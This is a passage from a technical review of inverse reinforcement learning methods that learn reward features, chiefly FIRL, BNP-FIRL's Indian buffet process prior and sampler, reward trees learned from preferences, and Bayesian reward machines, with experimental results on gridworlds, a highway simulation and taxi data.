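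The table shows how often each learned policy failed to predict the expert's action, how far its average features were from the expert's, and its average speed.

| Method | Lawful: mispredicted | Lawful: feature distance | Lawful: speed | Outlaw: mispredicted | Outlaw: feature distance | Outlaw: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
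| MMPBoost S | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost L | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 25.6% | 0.067 | 1.795 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

The misprediction rates differ little. FIRL mispredicts 22.9% of the lawful driver's actions and MMP 27.0%, and even the random baseline is less than 20 points behind FIRL. The methods differ more in feature distance, which is 0.025 for FIRL and 0.111 for MMP. This difference shows in the driving, where the policies from MMP and standard MMPBoost go a short way and then slow down to speed 1. Only FIRL and MMPBoost S come close to the experts' speeds.

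However, a matching average speed can be misleading. MMPBoost S exactly matches the lawful driver's average speed, but in the videos it sometimes speeds in the right lane, and when imitating the outlaw it often speeds near police cars. The researchers also gave it an advantage by supplying a starting feature they knew was relevant. MMPBoost L did worse on speed and broke the same rules.

Levine and colleagues attribute the results to the distractors, which MMPBoost cannot discard. FIRL adds an atomic feature to the reward only if splitting on it reduces the error. The results support this explanation only indirectly, because the researchers compared whole algorithms on a task with many distractors and did not vary the number of distractors. The table also does not report the spread across repeated runs, so the small differences between the two restricted versions of MMPBoost may be due to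 chance.

### Noisy demonstrations

FIRL's constraints assume that experts act optimally for their own rewards, as the highway experts did. In the corridor example, suppose the expert pauses once for a step in cell 5 and then walks on. The constraints then require both staying in cell 5 and stepping right to be optimal, because the expert did both. If the other cells before the end have a reward of zero, cell 5 needs a reward 0.9⁴ times that of cell 10, or about two thirds as large. The tree needs another leaf to represent this reward, and on a new map the agent would seek out similar cells.

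In 2011, Levine and colleagues measured the effect on 32 × 32 objectworlds with two colours and an expert that followed the maximum entropy model. They gave each algorithm between 4 and 128 demonstrated paths of 8 steps and repeated every test in 8 random environments. FIRL needs discrete features, so they gave it 128 yes/no features, one for each combination of inner or outer colour and distance from 1 to 32.

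FIRL improved with more demonstrations but always trailed GPIRL, the researchers' new Gaussian-process method. With 16 or more paths, GPIRL's reward led to policies as good as those from the true reward. In a second test with 32 paths, the researchers raised the number of colours from 2 to 12, which gave up to 768 yes/no features for 256 recorded steps. GPIRL stayed accurate, and FIRL again did worse. The researchers think FIRL probably did worse because the demonstrations were suboptimal.

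GPIRL assumes the same model of the expert, so a mistake doesn't have to become optimal. It models the reward as a Gaussian process, in which states with similar features have similar rewards. The similarity between feature vectors x and y is

k(x, y) = β exp(−½ Σₖ λₖ (xₖ − yₖ)²),

where β sets the overall scale and each feature k has a learned weight λₖ. If λₖ is close to zero, states can differ in that feature without affecting the similarity, so the method in effect drops the feature. A penalty on the weights encourages this. GPIRL can therefore ignore distractors without a tree.

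GPIRL's reward is less readable because it is predicted from a set of reference points instead of given by a few formulas. It is also harder to calculate, because GPIRL has to invert a matrix, which takes computation that grows with the cube of the number of reference points. The experiments kept that number below the number of states by using the states on the demonstrated paths and some random ones. They also restarted the search several times because it can settle on a poor local solution.

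The comparison supports FIRL's approach in one respect, because hard constraints evidently hurt FIRL less than a poor choice of features hurt the other margin methods. Levine and colleagues also tested MMP, MMPBoost, LEARCH and the method of Abbeel and Ng on these tasks, and found that FIRL, GPIRL and a linear maximum entropy method consistently did better. On a highway task with human demonstrations, they list FIRL among the three best methods, with GPIRL and a version of the linear method that favours sparse weights.

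*Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* concludes from the 2011 paper by Levine and colleagues that FIRL has limited ability to represent nonlinear rewards. But Levine and colleagues class FIRL among the methods that learn nonlinear rewards, and blame the noise in the demonstrations instead.

### Discrete states, hand-made features and conjunctions

Bobu and colleagues, who work on robot arms, acknowledge that FIRL performs well in discrete MDPs. They object that it does not suit continuous state spaces, uses hand-made integer features instead of raw states, and requires a reward that can be expressed with logical conjunctions.

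FIRL cannot learn directly in a continuous state space, because its quadratic program has unknowns for every state. The space must first be divided into cells, and dividing each joint angle of a seven-joint arm into 10 intervals already gives 10 million cells, before counting velocities or objects. Continuous states are less of a problem for the learned reward, because a test such as "closer than 3" works equally well on a continuous distance. One could learn the tree in a small discrete environment and use it in a continuous one with a different planner, but the highway and objectworld experiments provide no evidence of how well that would work.

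FIRL still needs hand-made features, but it reduces the work of supplying them. Irrelevant atomic features do less harm than they do in MMPBoost, so a person can supply a long list. But in Bobu and colleagues' example of a robot that should keep a cup away from a laptop, a person would still have to think of including the distance to the laptop as a feature.

The objection about conjunctions is the weakest, because a tree can represent any function of yes/no features by giving every combination its own leaf. An "or" is two leaves with equal rewards. In practice, the limit is the size of the tree. Suppose each of 10 independent yes/no features adds a different power of two to the reward. A linear method needs 10 weights, but a tree needs 1,024 leaves, and the demonstrations would have to cover enough of them. A tree also needs many constant steps to approximate a smooth reward, such as one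 that falls steadily with distance. BNP-FIRL partly avoids this problem because its conjunctions can overlap, so their weights add up.

### Reward trees learned from preferences

Bewley and Lecue's later *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2022) also learns a reward tree, but from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A person looks at two recorded trajectories and states which is better and how strongly. As in FIRL, every situation falls into exactly one leaf, and each leaf has one reward. But the tests compare a coordinate of the raw state or action with a threshold, such as "distance to goal at least 5.84", so nobody has to supply yes/no features or divide the space into cells. The method also needs no transition probabilities or quadratic program.

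The algorithm first turns the comparisons into a score μᵢ for each trajectory i, using a standard statistical model of pairwise judgements. It then has to divide each score among the steps of the trajectory. Without further information, it gives each of the T steps an equal share, μᵢ/T. The reward of leaf x is the average share over all steps in that leaf:

rₓ = Σᵢ Nₓᵢ (μᵢ/T) / Σᵢ Nₓᵢ,

where Nₓᵢ is the number of steps that trajectory i spends in the leaf. For example, let a good trajectory score 10 and a bad one 0, with 10 steps each. If the good one spends 8 steps in a leaf and the bad one spends 2, the leaf gets a reward of 0.8.

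The algorithm grows the tree by choosing the splits that most reduce the squared error of these shares, until the tree reaches a maximum size. It then prunes one split at a time and keeps the tree size that best predicts the person's comparisons, after a penalty for each leaf. It repeats this growing and pruning as new comparisons arrive. It also chooses which trajectories to compare, favouring those with high or uncertain scores.

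Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, driving a car to a goal and crossing a maze with lava to reach food. Each test used 600 to 620 comparisons, which they estimate would take a person about one hour. They then trained an agent on the learned reward and scored the agent with the task's original, hand-written reward.

When a program made the comparisons from the original reward, the agents matched those trained on that reward in the pendulum and car tasks and did slightly worse in the other two. The best tree for the maze had 9 leaves. The researchers also collected comparisons from 62 people who did not know the original reward. Agents trained on these comparisons did almost as well in the pendulum and landing tasks but failed in the other two. Participants' ranking of how hard the tasks were to judge predicted in which tasks the agents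 would succeed.

The trees showed why the car task failed. The highest reward was correctly given for being close to the goal, but other leaves penalized the car for leaving a narrow horizontal corridor and rewarded it for facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, so it had mostly reached goals that lay straight ahead, and good trajectories rarely left the corridor. Dividing the score equally then gave credit to the corridor itself. In the maze, the reward covered the whole upper third because most trajectories that reached it went on to the food.

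This is the same problem as two colours that happen to lie close together in objectworld. A tree makes the mistake visible but doesn't prevent it. Better data does help. In one run, one person compared trajectories while the agents were still learning, and the researchers fixed the reward after 100 episodes. The agents later drifted away from the task. For instance, the spacecraft received a high reward for being near the ground at any speed, so it crashed. In a second run, the researchers spread the same number of comparisons over more episodes. The new tree penalised falling faster than a threshold, and the spacecraft landed softly.

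Two methods from 2024 return to demonstrations but use neither a tree nor yes/no features. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generate polynomials of continuous state variables as candidates and keep those whose totals along a trajectory correlate with the trajectory's probability. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) builds a small set of nonlinear functions of the state from the expert's trajectories alone. It describes FIRL and BNP-FIRL as depending on relevant atomic features, which its own method does not assume.

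## BNP-FIRL: an Indian buffet process prior over logical features

FIRL must fit every mistake the expert makes, and its leaves can never overlap. BNP-FIRL (Bayesian nonparametric feature construction for inverse reinforcement learning) removes both limits. Choi and Kim kept FIRL's logical formulas but searched for them by sampling. They started from Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL, which combines the softmax model of a noisy expert with a prior, a probability distribution expressing what one expects of the reward before seeing any demonstrations. Bayesian IRL places this prior on a table with one number per state, while BNP-FIRL places it on lists of composite features and their weights.

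The number of composite features is unknown, so the prior must give a probability to feature lists of any length. Choi and Kim based their prior on the Indian buffet process (IBP), a distribution over binary matrices with a fixed number of rows and an unlimited number of columns.

### Customers and dishes

*The Indian Buffet Process* (Griffiths and Ghahramani, 2011) describes the distribution using a restaurant whose buffet has infinitely many dishes. Customers enter one at a time. The first takes a number of dishes drawn from Poisson(α), the Poisson distribution over the counts 0, 1, 2 and so on with mean α. Customer i takes each previously tried dish k with probability mₖ/i, where mₖ is the number of earlier customers who took it, and then tries a Poisson(α/i) number of new dishes. A matrix Z records the choices, with a row for each customer, a column for each dish and a 1 wherever a customer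 took a dish.

In BNP-FIRL, the customers are atomic features and the dishes are composite features. A 1 in row m and column k means that atomic feature m is part of the conjunction that forms composite feature k.

Suppose α = 1 and there are three atomic features, A (near colour 1), B (near colour 2) and C (near colour 3). Here is one possible draw.

1. A enters a Poisson(1) number of composite features. The draw is two, which has probability 0.18.
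2. B joins each of these with probability 1/2. It joins both (probability 0.25) and starts no new ones (probability 0.61, from Poisson(1/2)).
3. C joins each of the two with probability 2/3. It joins neither (probability 0.11) and starts one new composite feature (probability 0.24, from Poisson(1/3)).

| Z | Composite 1 | Composite 2 | Composite 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
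| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The whole draw has a probability of about 0.0007. The same three columns would have had the same probability if C had come first, then A, then B. In general, the order of the customers does not affect the probability of a set of columns, provided one ignores the order of the columns. This property, called exchangeability, suits atomic features because a person's list of them has no meaningful order.

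Customer i adds α/i new dishes on average, so the expected number of dishes after M customers is

α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M) = αH_M,

where H_M is the M-th harmonic number. With α = 1 and the 128 atomic features of a four-colour objectworld, this gives about 5.4 composite features. The actual number follows a Poisson distribution with that mean, so it typically varies by two or three. Doubling the list to 256 atomic features would add only 0.7 to the expected number. A person can therefore supply a long list without making the prior expect many more composite features.

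However, the conjunctions are often long under this prior. Customers are exchangeable, so each atomic feature enters α composite features on average, just as the first does. With α = 1 and M = 128, the matrix has on average 128 ones in about 5.4 columns, or roughly 24 atomic features per conjunction. Griffiths and Ghahramani's formulas also imply that the expected number of composite features with exactly m atomic features is α/m, so almost half of the 5.4 would have more than ten.

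Conjunctions that long are nearly useless in objectworld. Suppose a conjunction contains six distance tests for each of the four colours, each negated at random. Most combinations are contradictory, such as "closer than 3 and not closer than 9". Only 7 of the 64 patterns of negation are possible for each colour, so only about one such conjunction in 7,000 could ever be true. BNP-FIRL therefore needs another way to keep its formulas short.

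### The model and its priors

Choi and Kim describe the composite features with a vector and two matrices.

- x has one yes/no entry per atomic feature. If xₘ = 0, atomic feature m plays no part in any composite feature.
- Z has M rows and K columns. Zₘₖ = 1 puts atomic feature m into composite feature k.
- U has the same shape. Uₘₖ = 1 means that atomic feature m appears in composite feature k as it is, and Uₘₖ = 0 means that it appears negated.

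Composite feature k is the conjunction of all atomic features m for which xₘ = 1 and Zₘₖ = 1, with U determining which are negated. The reward is again r = Φw, with one weight per composite feature.

In the small draw, let x switch on A and B and switch off C. Let U leave A and B unnegated in the first column and negate B in the second. The composite features are then "A and B", "A and not B" and an empty conjunction, which holds everywhere. Weights of 1 and −2 on the first two reproduce Choi and Kim's objectworld reward. The weight on the empty conjunction adds the same amount to every state's reward, so it doesn't affect the policy.

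Each part has its own prior:

- Z follows the IBP with parameter α.
- Each entry of U is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2.
- Each entry of x is 1 with probability κ, and κ follows a Beta(β₁, β₂) distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1 and has mean β₁/(β₁ + β₂).
- The weights are independent, and the user chooses their distribution, for example normal or Laplace.

The prior on the composite features is the product P(Φ | α, β) = P(x | β) P(Z | α) P(U). Bayes' rule combines it with the demonstrations D into the posterior, the probability of the features and weights after seeing the data:

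P(Φ, w | D) ∝ P(D | Φ, w, η) P(w) P(Φ | α, β).

The first factor on the right is the softmax likelihood for the reward Φw and confidence η.

α and β control two kinds of sparsity. A smaller α makes the prior expect fewer composite features. A smaller β₁ relative to β₂ makes it expect fewer atomic features in use, counted over all the formulas together. The second kind solves the problem of long conjunctions. If x switches on only 6 of the 128 atomic features, no conjunction can have more than six parts. By exchangeability, we can treat the six as the first customers, so the expected number of nonempty composite features is αH₆, or 2.45 for α = 1.

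Choi and Kim took x from *The Infinite Hierarchical Factor Regression Model* (Rai and Daumé, 2009), which used an IBP to find groups of genes that act together. Most genes in the data belonged to no group. In an ordinary IBP, an irrelevant gene is still likely to join a popular group. This lowered the likelihood only slightly in Rai and Daumé's model, because each membership had its own strength, which could shrink to zero. They therefore let some customers (genes) leave the restaurant before taking any dishes. Memberships in BNP-FIRL have no strengths, so a distractor that joins a conjunction changes the states where the conjunction holds. The likelihood falls if this change affects the expert's behaviour, but a test that is true in nearly every relevant state can stay with little effect on the likelihood.

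There are at most 3^M distinct conjunctions, but the IBP allows any number of columns. Choi and Kim justify this by noting that columns may repeat. Duplicates are harmless because two copies of a formula with weights 1 and 2 are equivalent to one copy with weight 3.

### One sweep of the sampler

Choi and Kim cannot compute the posterior directly, so they draw samples from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The algorithm starts from some setting of x, Z, U and w and changes it piece by piece, following rules that should make it visit each setting in proportion to its posterior probability.

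The BNP-FIRL sampler uses two kinds of step. In a Gibbs step, it redraws one variable given the current values of all the others. For a yes/no variable, it multiplies the likelihood by the prior for both values and picks a value with probability proportional to the result. In a Metropolis–Hastings step, it proposes a change, accepts it with probability min(1, ρ), and otherwise keeps the old values. Here ρ compares the settings before and after the change.

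One sweep consists of five operations:

1. Redraw each xₘ with a Gibbs step.
2. Redraw each Uₘₖ with a Gibbs step.
3. For each atomic feature m, redraw Zₘₖ for every composite feature k that contains at least one other atomic feature.
4. Before moving on to the next atomic feature, propose new composite features that contain only m.
5. Propose a new value for each weight.

For xₘ, let n be the number of other atomic features that are switched on. The prior odds of switching m on are β₁ + n to β₂ + M − 1 − n. With β₁ = 1, β₂ = 9, M = 128 and n = 5, they are 6 to 131, so the algorithm switches m on with probability 1/2 when doing so makes the demonstrations about 22 times as likely. Choi and Kim print M where the derivation gives M − 1, as Rai and Daumé do in their version. This changes the odds in the example only slightly, to 6 to 132.

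The prior gives both values of Uₘₖ the same probability, so it doesn't affect how the algorithm resamples Uₘₖ. If the demonstrations are nine times as likely with atomic feature m negated as without, the algorithm negates it with probability 0.9.

For Zₘₖ, let n be the number of other atomic features in composite feature k. The prior odds of including m are n to M − n, because exchangeability lets us treat m as the last of M customers, who takes dish k with probability n/M.

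New composite features come from the prior. The algorithm draws their number K⁺ from a Poisson distribution, puts atomic feature m into each of them, and draws their signs and weights at random. It accepts them all together with probability min(1, ρ_Z), where

ρ_Z = P(D | old and new features) / P(D | old features).

For a weight wₖ, the algorithm draws a proposal w′ from a normal distribution centred on wₖ and accepts it with probability min(1, ρ_w), where

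ρ_w = [P(D | w′) P(w′)] / [P(D | wₖ) P(wₖ)].

A conjunction therefore grows one atomic feature at a time. In objectworld, the algorithm might first accept "A" with a negative weight, because the expert tends to avoid colour 1. Until B is added to this composite feature, B's sign has no effect on the reward, so the algorithm flips it at random in every sweep and tries both "A and B" and "A and not B" sooner or later. With M = 128, the prior odds of adding B are 1 to 127. With 50 trajectories of 20 steps, an average improvement of 0.5% in the probability of each recorded action is enough to overcome these odds. Each comparison of likelihoods requires solving the MDP for a changed reward, which accounts for most of the method's computation.

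### The rate of new features, and a missing step

Choi and Kim draw K⁺ from Poisson(α/m) in their text, where m is the atomic feature's position in the list, but from Poisson(α/M) in their algorithm, where M is the number of atomic features. Exchangeability requires α/M during sampling, because all the other rows already exist and each atomic feature is treated as the last customer. The rate α/m is correct when the matrix is first generated, since customer m then has only m − 1 predecessors. Griffiths and Ghahramani also derive α divided by the number of rows for their sampler.

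The choice of rate matters because ρ_Z contains only likelihoods. *Nonparametric Bayesian sparse factor models with application to gene expression modeling* (Knowles and Ghahramani, 2011) gives the general rule, which multiplies the likelihood ratio by P(K⁺)/J(K⁺), where P is the prior probability of adding K⁺ columns and J is the probability of proposing them. If the algorithm proposes from the prior, P(K⁺)/J(K⁺) is 1. With the rate α/m and no correction, the algorithm would propose new composite features 128 times as often for the first atomic feature in the list as for the last, and the result would depend on the order of the list. For α = 1 and a single new composite feature, the missing factor at m = 1 is (1/128)e^(1 − 1/128), or about 0.02.

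(Knowles and Ghahramani themselves print α/(D − 1) for a matrix with D rows. This is almost the same as α/D when there are many rows.)

The printed algorithm also has no way to remove a composite feature. It redraws Zₘₖ only if composite feature k contains another atomic feature, so it can never remove the last atomic feature from a conjunction. If xₘ = 0, a new composite feature that contains only m is an empty conjunction, which adds a constant to the reward. This doesn't change the likelihood, so ρ_Z = 1 and the algorithm always accepts the new feature. With a sparse x, the matrix would gain almost α columns per sweep and lose none.

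In Griffiths and Ghahramani's sampler, a column disappears as soon as the algorithm reaches the only row that uses it. They add that this is exact for sampling from the prior but only a heuristic for sampling from a posterior, because which variables the algorithm redraws then depends on the current state. A valid repair is to propose replacing all the columns that only row m uses with a fresh draw from the prior. ρ_Z compares the likelihood with the new columns to the likelihood with the old ones. If the draw is empty and the proposal is accepted, the old columns disappear.

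Choi and Kim report only four composite features for objectworld, so their program probably removes columns in some way. Readers can check this in KAIST AIPR Lab's public Matlab implementation, *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for IRL*.

A correct sampler can still be slow. With α = 1 and M = 128, it proposes one new composite feature per sweep on average, so it proposes one that starts from a particular atomic feature about once in 128 sweeps. Knowles and Ghahramani had the same problem with their gene data, so they proposed new columns more often than under the prior and corrected for this in the acceptance rule. Griffiths and Ghahramani describe another remedy from a model of film ratings, whose sampler sometimes splits a column in two or merges two columns. In BNP-FIRL, such a step could turn "A" into "A and B" and "A and not B" without the sampler having to propose a second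 composite feature from scratch.

### An average reward and a single list of features

After many sweeps, Choi and Kim have a long sequence of samples, each with its own features and weights. They use the samples in two ways.

To estimate the reward, BNP-FIRL computes r = Φw for each sample and averages the results. This posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error. Planning with it also maximizes expected value. For a fixed policy and known transitions, value is linear in the reward, so a policy's expected value over the sampled rewards equals its value under their average.

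Unlike the reward, the features can't be meaningfully averaged across samples, because the number of columns in Φ varies. Even when the number is the same, the columns may represent different features. One sample might express the objectworld reward with "A and B" and "A and not B", and another with "A" and "A and B". Averaging the two rewards is harmless because they are the same, but averaging the first columns would mix "A and B" with "A", and the result would not be a logical formula.

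BNP-FIRL plans with a reward averaged over posterior samples. An average over 1,000 samples with four composite features each can involve up to 4,000 conjunctions, so Choi and Kim display only the sample with the highest posterior probability. The displayed formulas therefore usually don't define the reward used for planning, and BNP-FIRL loses some of the readability that is its main advantage over GPIRL.

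Picking the best sample also requires comparing prior probabilities for different values of K, and here the exact formula for the IBP matters. Choi and Kim print a formula that Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich (2006), in *Bayesian nonparametric latent feature models*, derive for a fixed number of columns. The limit for an unlimited number is

P(Z) = α^K / (∏ₕ Kₕ!) · exp(−αH_M) · ∏ₖ (M − mₖ)! (mₖ − 1)! / M!,

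where K counts the nonempty columns, mₖ is the number of ones in column k, and Kₕ is the number of columns with the same pattern h. It again gives 0.0007 for the small draw. The steps of the sampler never use the full formula, so the difference affects only the choice of the displayed features.

Another weakness of that choice is that it depends on the units of the reward. Each extra weight multiplies the posterior by one more probability density, and the size of a density depends on those units. If we double all the rewards, halve η and stretch the prior on the weights to match, the model describes exactly the same behaviour, but each composite feature lowers the density by another factor of two. Changing the scale can therefore change how many features the best sample has. The posterior mean doesn't have this problem.

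### Selecting features or learning them

In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making*, Hahn and Zoubir (2017) object that this kind of method assumes the reward's features are known. They describe it "rather as a feature selection than feature learning" and say the IBP only infers the number of features.

BNP-FIRL does more than choose and weight the supplied features, since no weighting of those features alone can express the objectworld reward. Three of the four composite features in Choi and Kim's best objectworld sample are conjunctions that were not in the supplied list.

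The objection fits their taxi experiment better, where the atomic features were properties of roads and turns. Of the nine composite features in the best sample, five are single atomic features, such as "hard left turn" or "highway", one is the negation of an atomic feature, and only three combine several. On the taxi data, the method mostly selected atomic features, and its vector x comes from what Rai and Daumé called a feature selection prior.

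BNP-FIRL can also be described as selecting from the 3^M conjunctions, since the atomic features determine all of them in advance. But by that definition, almost every learning method is a form of selection. Fitting a regression tree selects from a finite set of trees, and a program that stores its parameters with limited precision selects from a finite set of parameter values.

The objection is stronger as a claim about information, because the method can't discover a property that nobody supplied. How much this limits the method depends on how specific the atomic features are. If a person supplies only tests such as "row below 5" and "column below 12" on a 32 × 32 grid, 62 in all, then every rectangle on the grid is a conjunction of at most four tests or their negations. The algorithm still has to find which regions matter, and few people would call that selection. But a rectangle learned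 on one map doesn't help on a map where the objects are in other places. Distance tests transfer because the person who wrote them already knew that distances to objects matter.

Hahn and Zoubir's own method also uses an IBP, but it starts from measurements instead of yes/no properties. It models each recorded state as a vector of D measurements, z = sF + noise. Each row of F is a feature, a pattern of nonnegative values over the D measurements, and s gives the strength of each feature in that state. The IBP is the prior over how many features there are and which measurements belong to each. Each feature k has its own probabilities P(u | k) for the actions u, and the expert chooses an action with probability proportional to Σₖ sₖ P(u | k). The sampler fits the features and the action probabilities together, so it is more likely to keep features that help predict the actions.

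This is feature learning in a fuller sense, since a feature can combine measurements in proportions that nobody specified. Somebody still has to choose the measurements, and the model assumes that they add up linearly. The model also learns a policy instead of a reward. Hahn and Zoubir leave out the transition probabilities, which they consider rarely known in practice. Without a reward or transition probabilities, the agent cannot replan when the environment changes.

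### Rewards that depend on history

The Bayesian approach works with any discrete structure that defines a reward, not only conjunctions, as long as one can assign the structure a prior probability and compute the expert's optimal values under that reward. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) applies the approach to reward machines, which express rewards that depend on earlier events.

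In one task, an agent has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without touching any decorations. Reaching the office earns a reward only if the agent has coffee, so no function of the agent's position alone can express the reward. A reward machine adds a finite set of memory states. The current memory state and a label for the place the agent visits, such as "coffee", "office" or "decoration", determine the reward and the next memory state. The coffee task needs three memory states: no coffee yet, carrying coffee and finished.

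If we combine the agent's position with the memory state, the reward depends only on the combined state, and the task is an ordinary MDP again. For any candidate machine, Topper and colleagues run the labels from the demonstrations through it to find the memory state at each step. They then solve the combined MDP and compute the softmax likelihood of the expert's actions, as in Bayesian IRL. Their prior favours simple machines, giving each transition a 3/4 probability of having no reward and a 3/5 probability of leaving the memory state unchanged.

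They do not average over machines because they consider it unclear what an average machine would be. One could average the rewards that two machines give to the same history, but this requires tracking both machines' memory states. Two machines with three memory states each can need nine combined states, and each further machine can multiply that number. In BNP-FIRL, every sampled reward is a vector over the same environment states, so the average is no larger than any single sample.

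Topper and colleagues therefore look for the single most probable machine by simulated annealing. This works like MCMC, but a "temperature" T makes the search accept poor changes freely at first and rarely later. Each step changes one or more randomly chosen transitions and rewards, and accepts the new machine with probability

min(1, (likelihood ratio)^(1/T) × prior ratio).

The temperature affects only the likelihood. Without the temperature, thousands of recorded actions would make the likelihood ratio so extreme that the prior would have no influence.

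BNP-FIRL was tested on three small gridworlds with a noisy expert. The results are from the best of three runs for each, and they compare the average reward per episode earned by the expert and by the learned policy.

| Task | Memory states | Demonstrations | Expert | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge, avoiding lava and water | 3 | 1,000 episodes of 25 steps | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deliver coffee | 3 | 100 episodes of 100 steps | 0.55 | 0.68 |
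| Deliver weak (1) or strong (2) coffee | 4 | 300 episodes of 100 steps | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learned policy can beat the expert because it optimises the inferred reward without the expert's mistakes. In the coffee task, the method found exactly the right machine. With two kinds of coffee, it made one error, which did not affect the best behaviour. In the recharging task, the true reward requires a wet agent to dry off before it recharges. The learned machine also rewarded wet agents for recharging, because the expert rarely got wet in the demonstrations. The test did not expose this error because the best route avoids the water, but the learned reward could fail on a map where the best route crosses it.

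People still choose the labels, which play the same role as atomic features, and the list of possible reward values. They also fix the number of memory states in advance, so the method is not nonparametric. The experiments used the correct number each time. Topper and colleagues suggest inferring the number with reversible jump MCMC, a form of sampling that can add and remove parameters. Knowles and Ghahramani avoided that technique because they found the IBP considerably simpler to implement. Griffiths and Ghahramani mention processes with an unlimited number of states among the structures that an IBP can describe, so an IBP might be another way to let a reward machine add states.

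## BNP-FIRL tested on grids, a simulated highway and taxi routes

Choi and Kim tested BNP-FIRL in two simulations, objectworld and the simulated highway, and on recorded taxi trips. In the simulations, where they had defined the true reward, they compared it with FIRL and with GPIRL, the Gaussian-process method of Levine and colleagues, and scored all three by expected value difference (EVD). For the taxi trips, where the true reward is unknown, they measured how well each method predicted the drivers' routes.

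### Objectworld

Choi and Kim generated 10 random training maps of 32 × 32 cells, and 10 transfer maps for each. Every demonstration had 20 steps. In one series of tests, they used four colours and varied the number of demonstrations. In another, they used 50 demonstrations and varied the number of colours. They ran both series with an optimal expert and again with a noisy one that picked a random action 20% of the time.

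With the optimal expert, BNP-FIRL had a lower EVD than FIRL and about the same EVD as GPIRL. With the noisy expert, it did better than both. Choi and Kim published these results only as graphs.

Objectworld suits BNP-FIRL well, because two conjunctions of the supplied distance tests express the true reward exactly. The result on noisy data is more surprising, because an expert who errs at a fixed rate fits neither BNP-FIRL's softmax model nor GPIRL's maximum entropy model. Choi and Kim conjecture that their likelihood is particularly robust to noise, but the two models are so similar that it isn't clear why one should handle noise much better. BNP-FIRL may also do better because it averages many sampled rewards while GPIRL searches for a single best one, or because a handful of formulas can't fit individual mistakes as easily as a smooth function with many reference points. The experiment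 doesn't separate these explanations.

### What the four formulas add up to

Choi and Kim print the composite features from one objectworld run. As before, A means near colour 1 and B means near colour 2.

| Composite feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| A and B | 8.61 |
| A and not B | −11.53 |
| A and not B, and colour 3 closer than 9 | −7.29 |
| colour 3 not closer than 9 | 0.51 |

The first two formulas are exactly the conjunctions in the true reward, with the correct distances of 3 and 2 picked from 32 possible distances for each colour. The other two involve colour 3, which does not affect the true reward. Because the formulas overlap, the reward of a state is the sum of the weights of all formulas that hold there.

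| State is near | True reward | Learned, colour 3 closer than 9 | Learned, colour 3 farther away |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither colour, or colour 2 only | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| colour 1 only | −2 | −18.82 | −11.02 |
| both colours | 1 | 8.61 | 9.12 |

The overall scale doesn't matter, but the ratios should match those in the true reward, where one step in a penalised cell cancels two steps in a cell near both colours. Close to colour 3, the learned ratio is 2.19, which is near the true value of 2. Farther away it is only 1.34, measured relative to the 0.51 reward for ordinary cells there. An agent with this reward would be more willing to cut through penalised cells when colour 3 is far away.

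The demonstrations probably contain little evidence against this mistake. An optimal expert avoids penalised cells whether the penalty is 11 or 19, and once entering one loses a lot of value, the softmax model already gives the expert's choice a probability close to 1. Cells far from colour 3 may also have been rare. About a quarter of the map is less than 9 away from any single object that isn't near the edges, so a few such objects would leave few cells at a distance of 9 or more.

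Someone who read the formulas as an explanation of the expert would get the main rule right but make two mistakes. The third formula suggests that the expert minds colour 1 more when colour 3 is close, and the fourth that the expert slightly prefers to stay away from colour 3. Neither is true. Reading one weight alone is also misleading. The weight on "A and not B" suggests a penalty of 11.53, but the penalty is 18.82 wherever colour 3 is close. One can check a suspicious formula by counting how many of the posterior samples contain it. A test that appears in the best sample but in few others deserves little trust. Choi and Kim do not report such counts.

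FIRL produced 21 features in the same comparison, and BNP-FIRL produced 4. Choi and Kim attribute FIRL's higher EVD mainly to its rule that each state has exactly one composite feature, while BNP-FIRL allows several. This rule explains only a small part of the difference in the number of features, because BNP-FIRL's four formulas define six different rewards, which a tree with six leaves could reproduce. Three leaves are enough for the true reward. FIRL's remaining leaves probably reflect differences that its optimisation step introduced into the reward and its tree then reproduced. One advantage of FIRL's longer list is that each leaf gives the reward of its states directly, so there are no weights to add up.

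### The highway

On the highway, the algorithms learned from 200 time steps of optimal driving, and Choi and Kim averaged the results over 10 random instances. BNP-FIRL again had a lower EVD than FIRL, but a slightly higher one than GPIRL. Choi and Kim also drew the learned rewards as pictures of the road, one for each speed. BNP-FIRL's and GPIRL's pictures looked very similar to the true reward. They argue that FIRL's looked very different because it had not found good features. FIRL's earlier success on a highway was in comparison with margin methods, which handle distractors badly, while BNP-FIRL and GPIRL both have ways to filter them out.

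Choi and Kim do not explain GPIRL's small lead on the highway, and they print no formulas for that task. One possible cause is that the highway reward needs more formulas than objectworld's. The driver wants to go as fast as possible, so different speeds need different rewards, and the rule about police needs further conjunctions. The sampler has to build each of these formulas from a single atomic feature.

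### Predicting taxi routes in San Francisco

The taxi data came from GPS recordings of taxis in San Francisco. Choi and Kim selected 500 trips by 10 taxis, totaling 1,137 miles, and matched them to a network of 20,531 road segments from OpenStreetMap.

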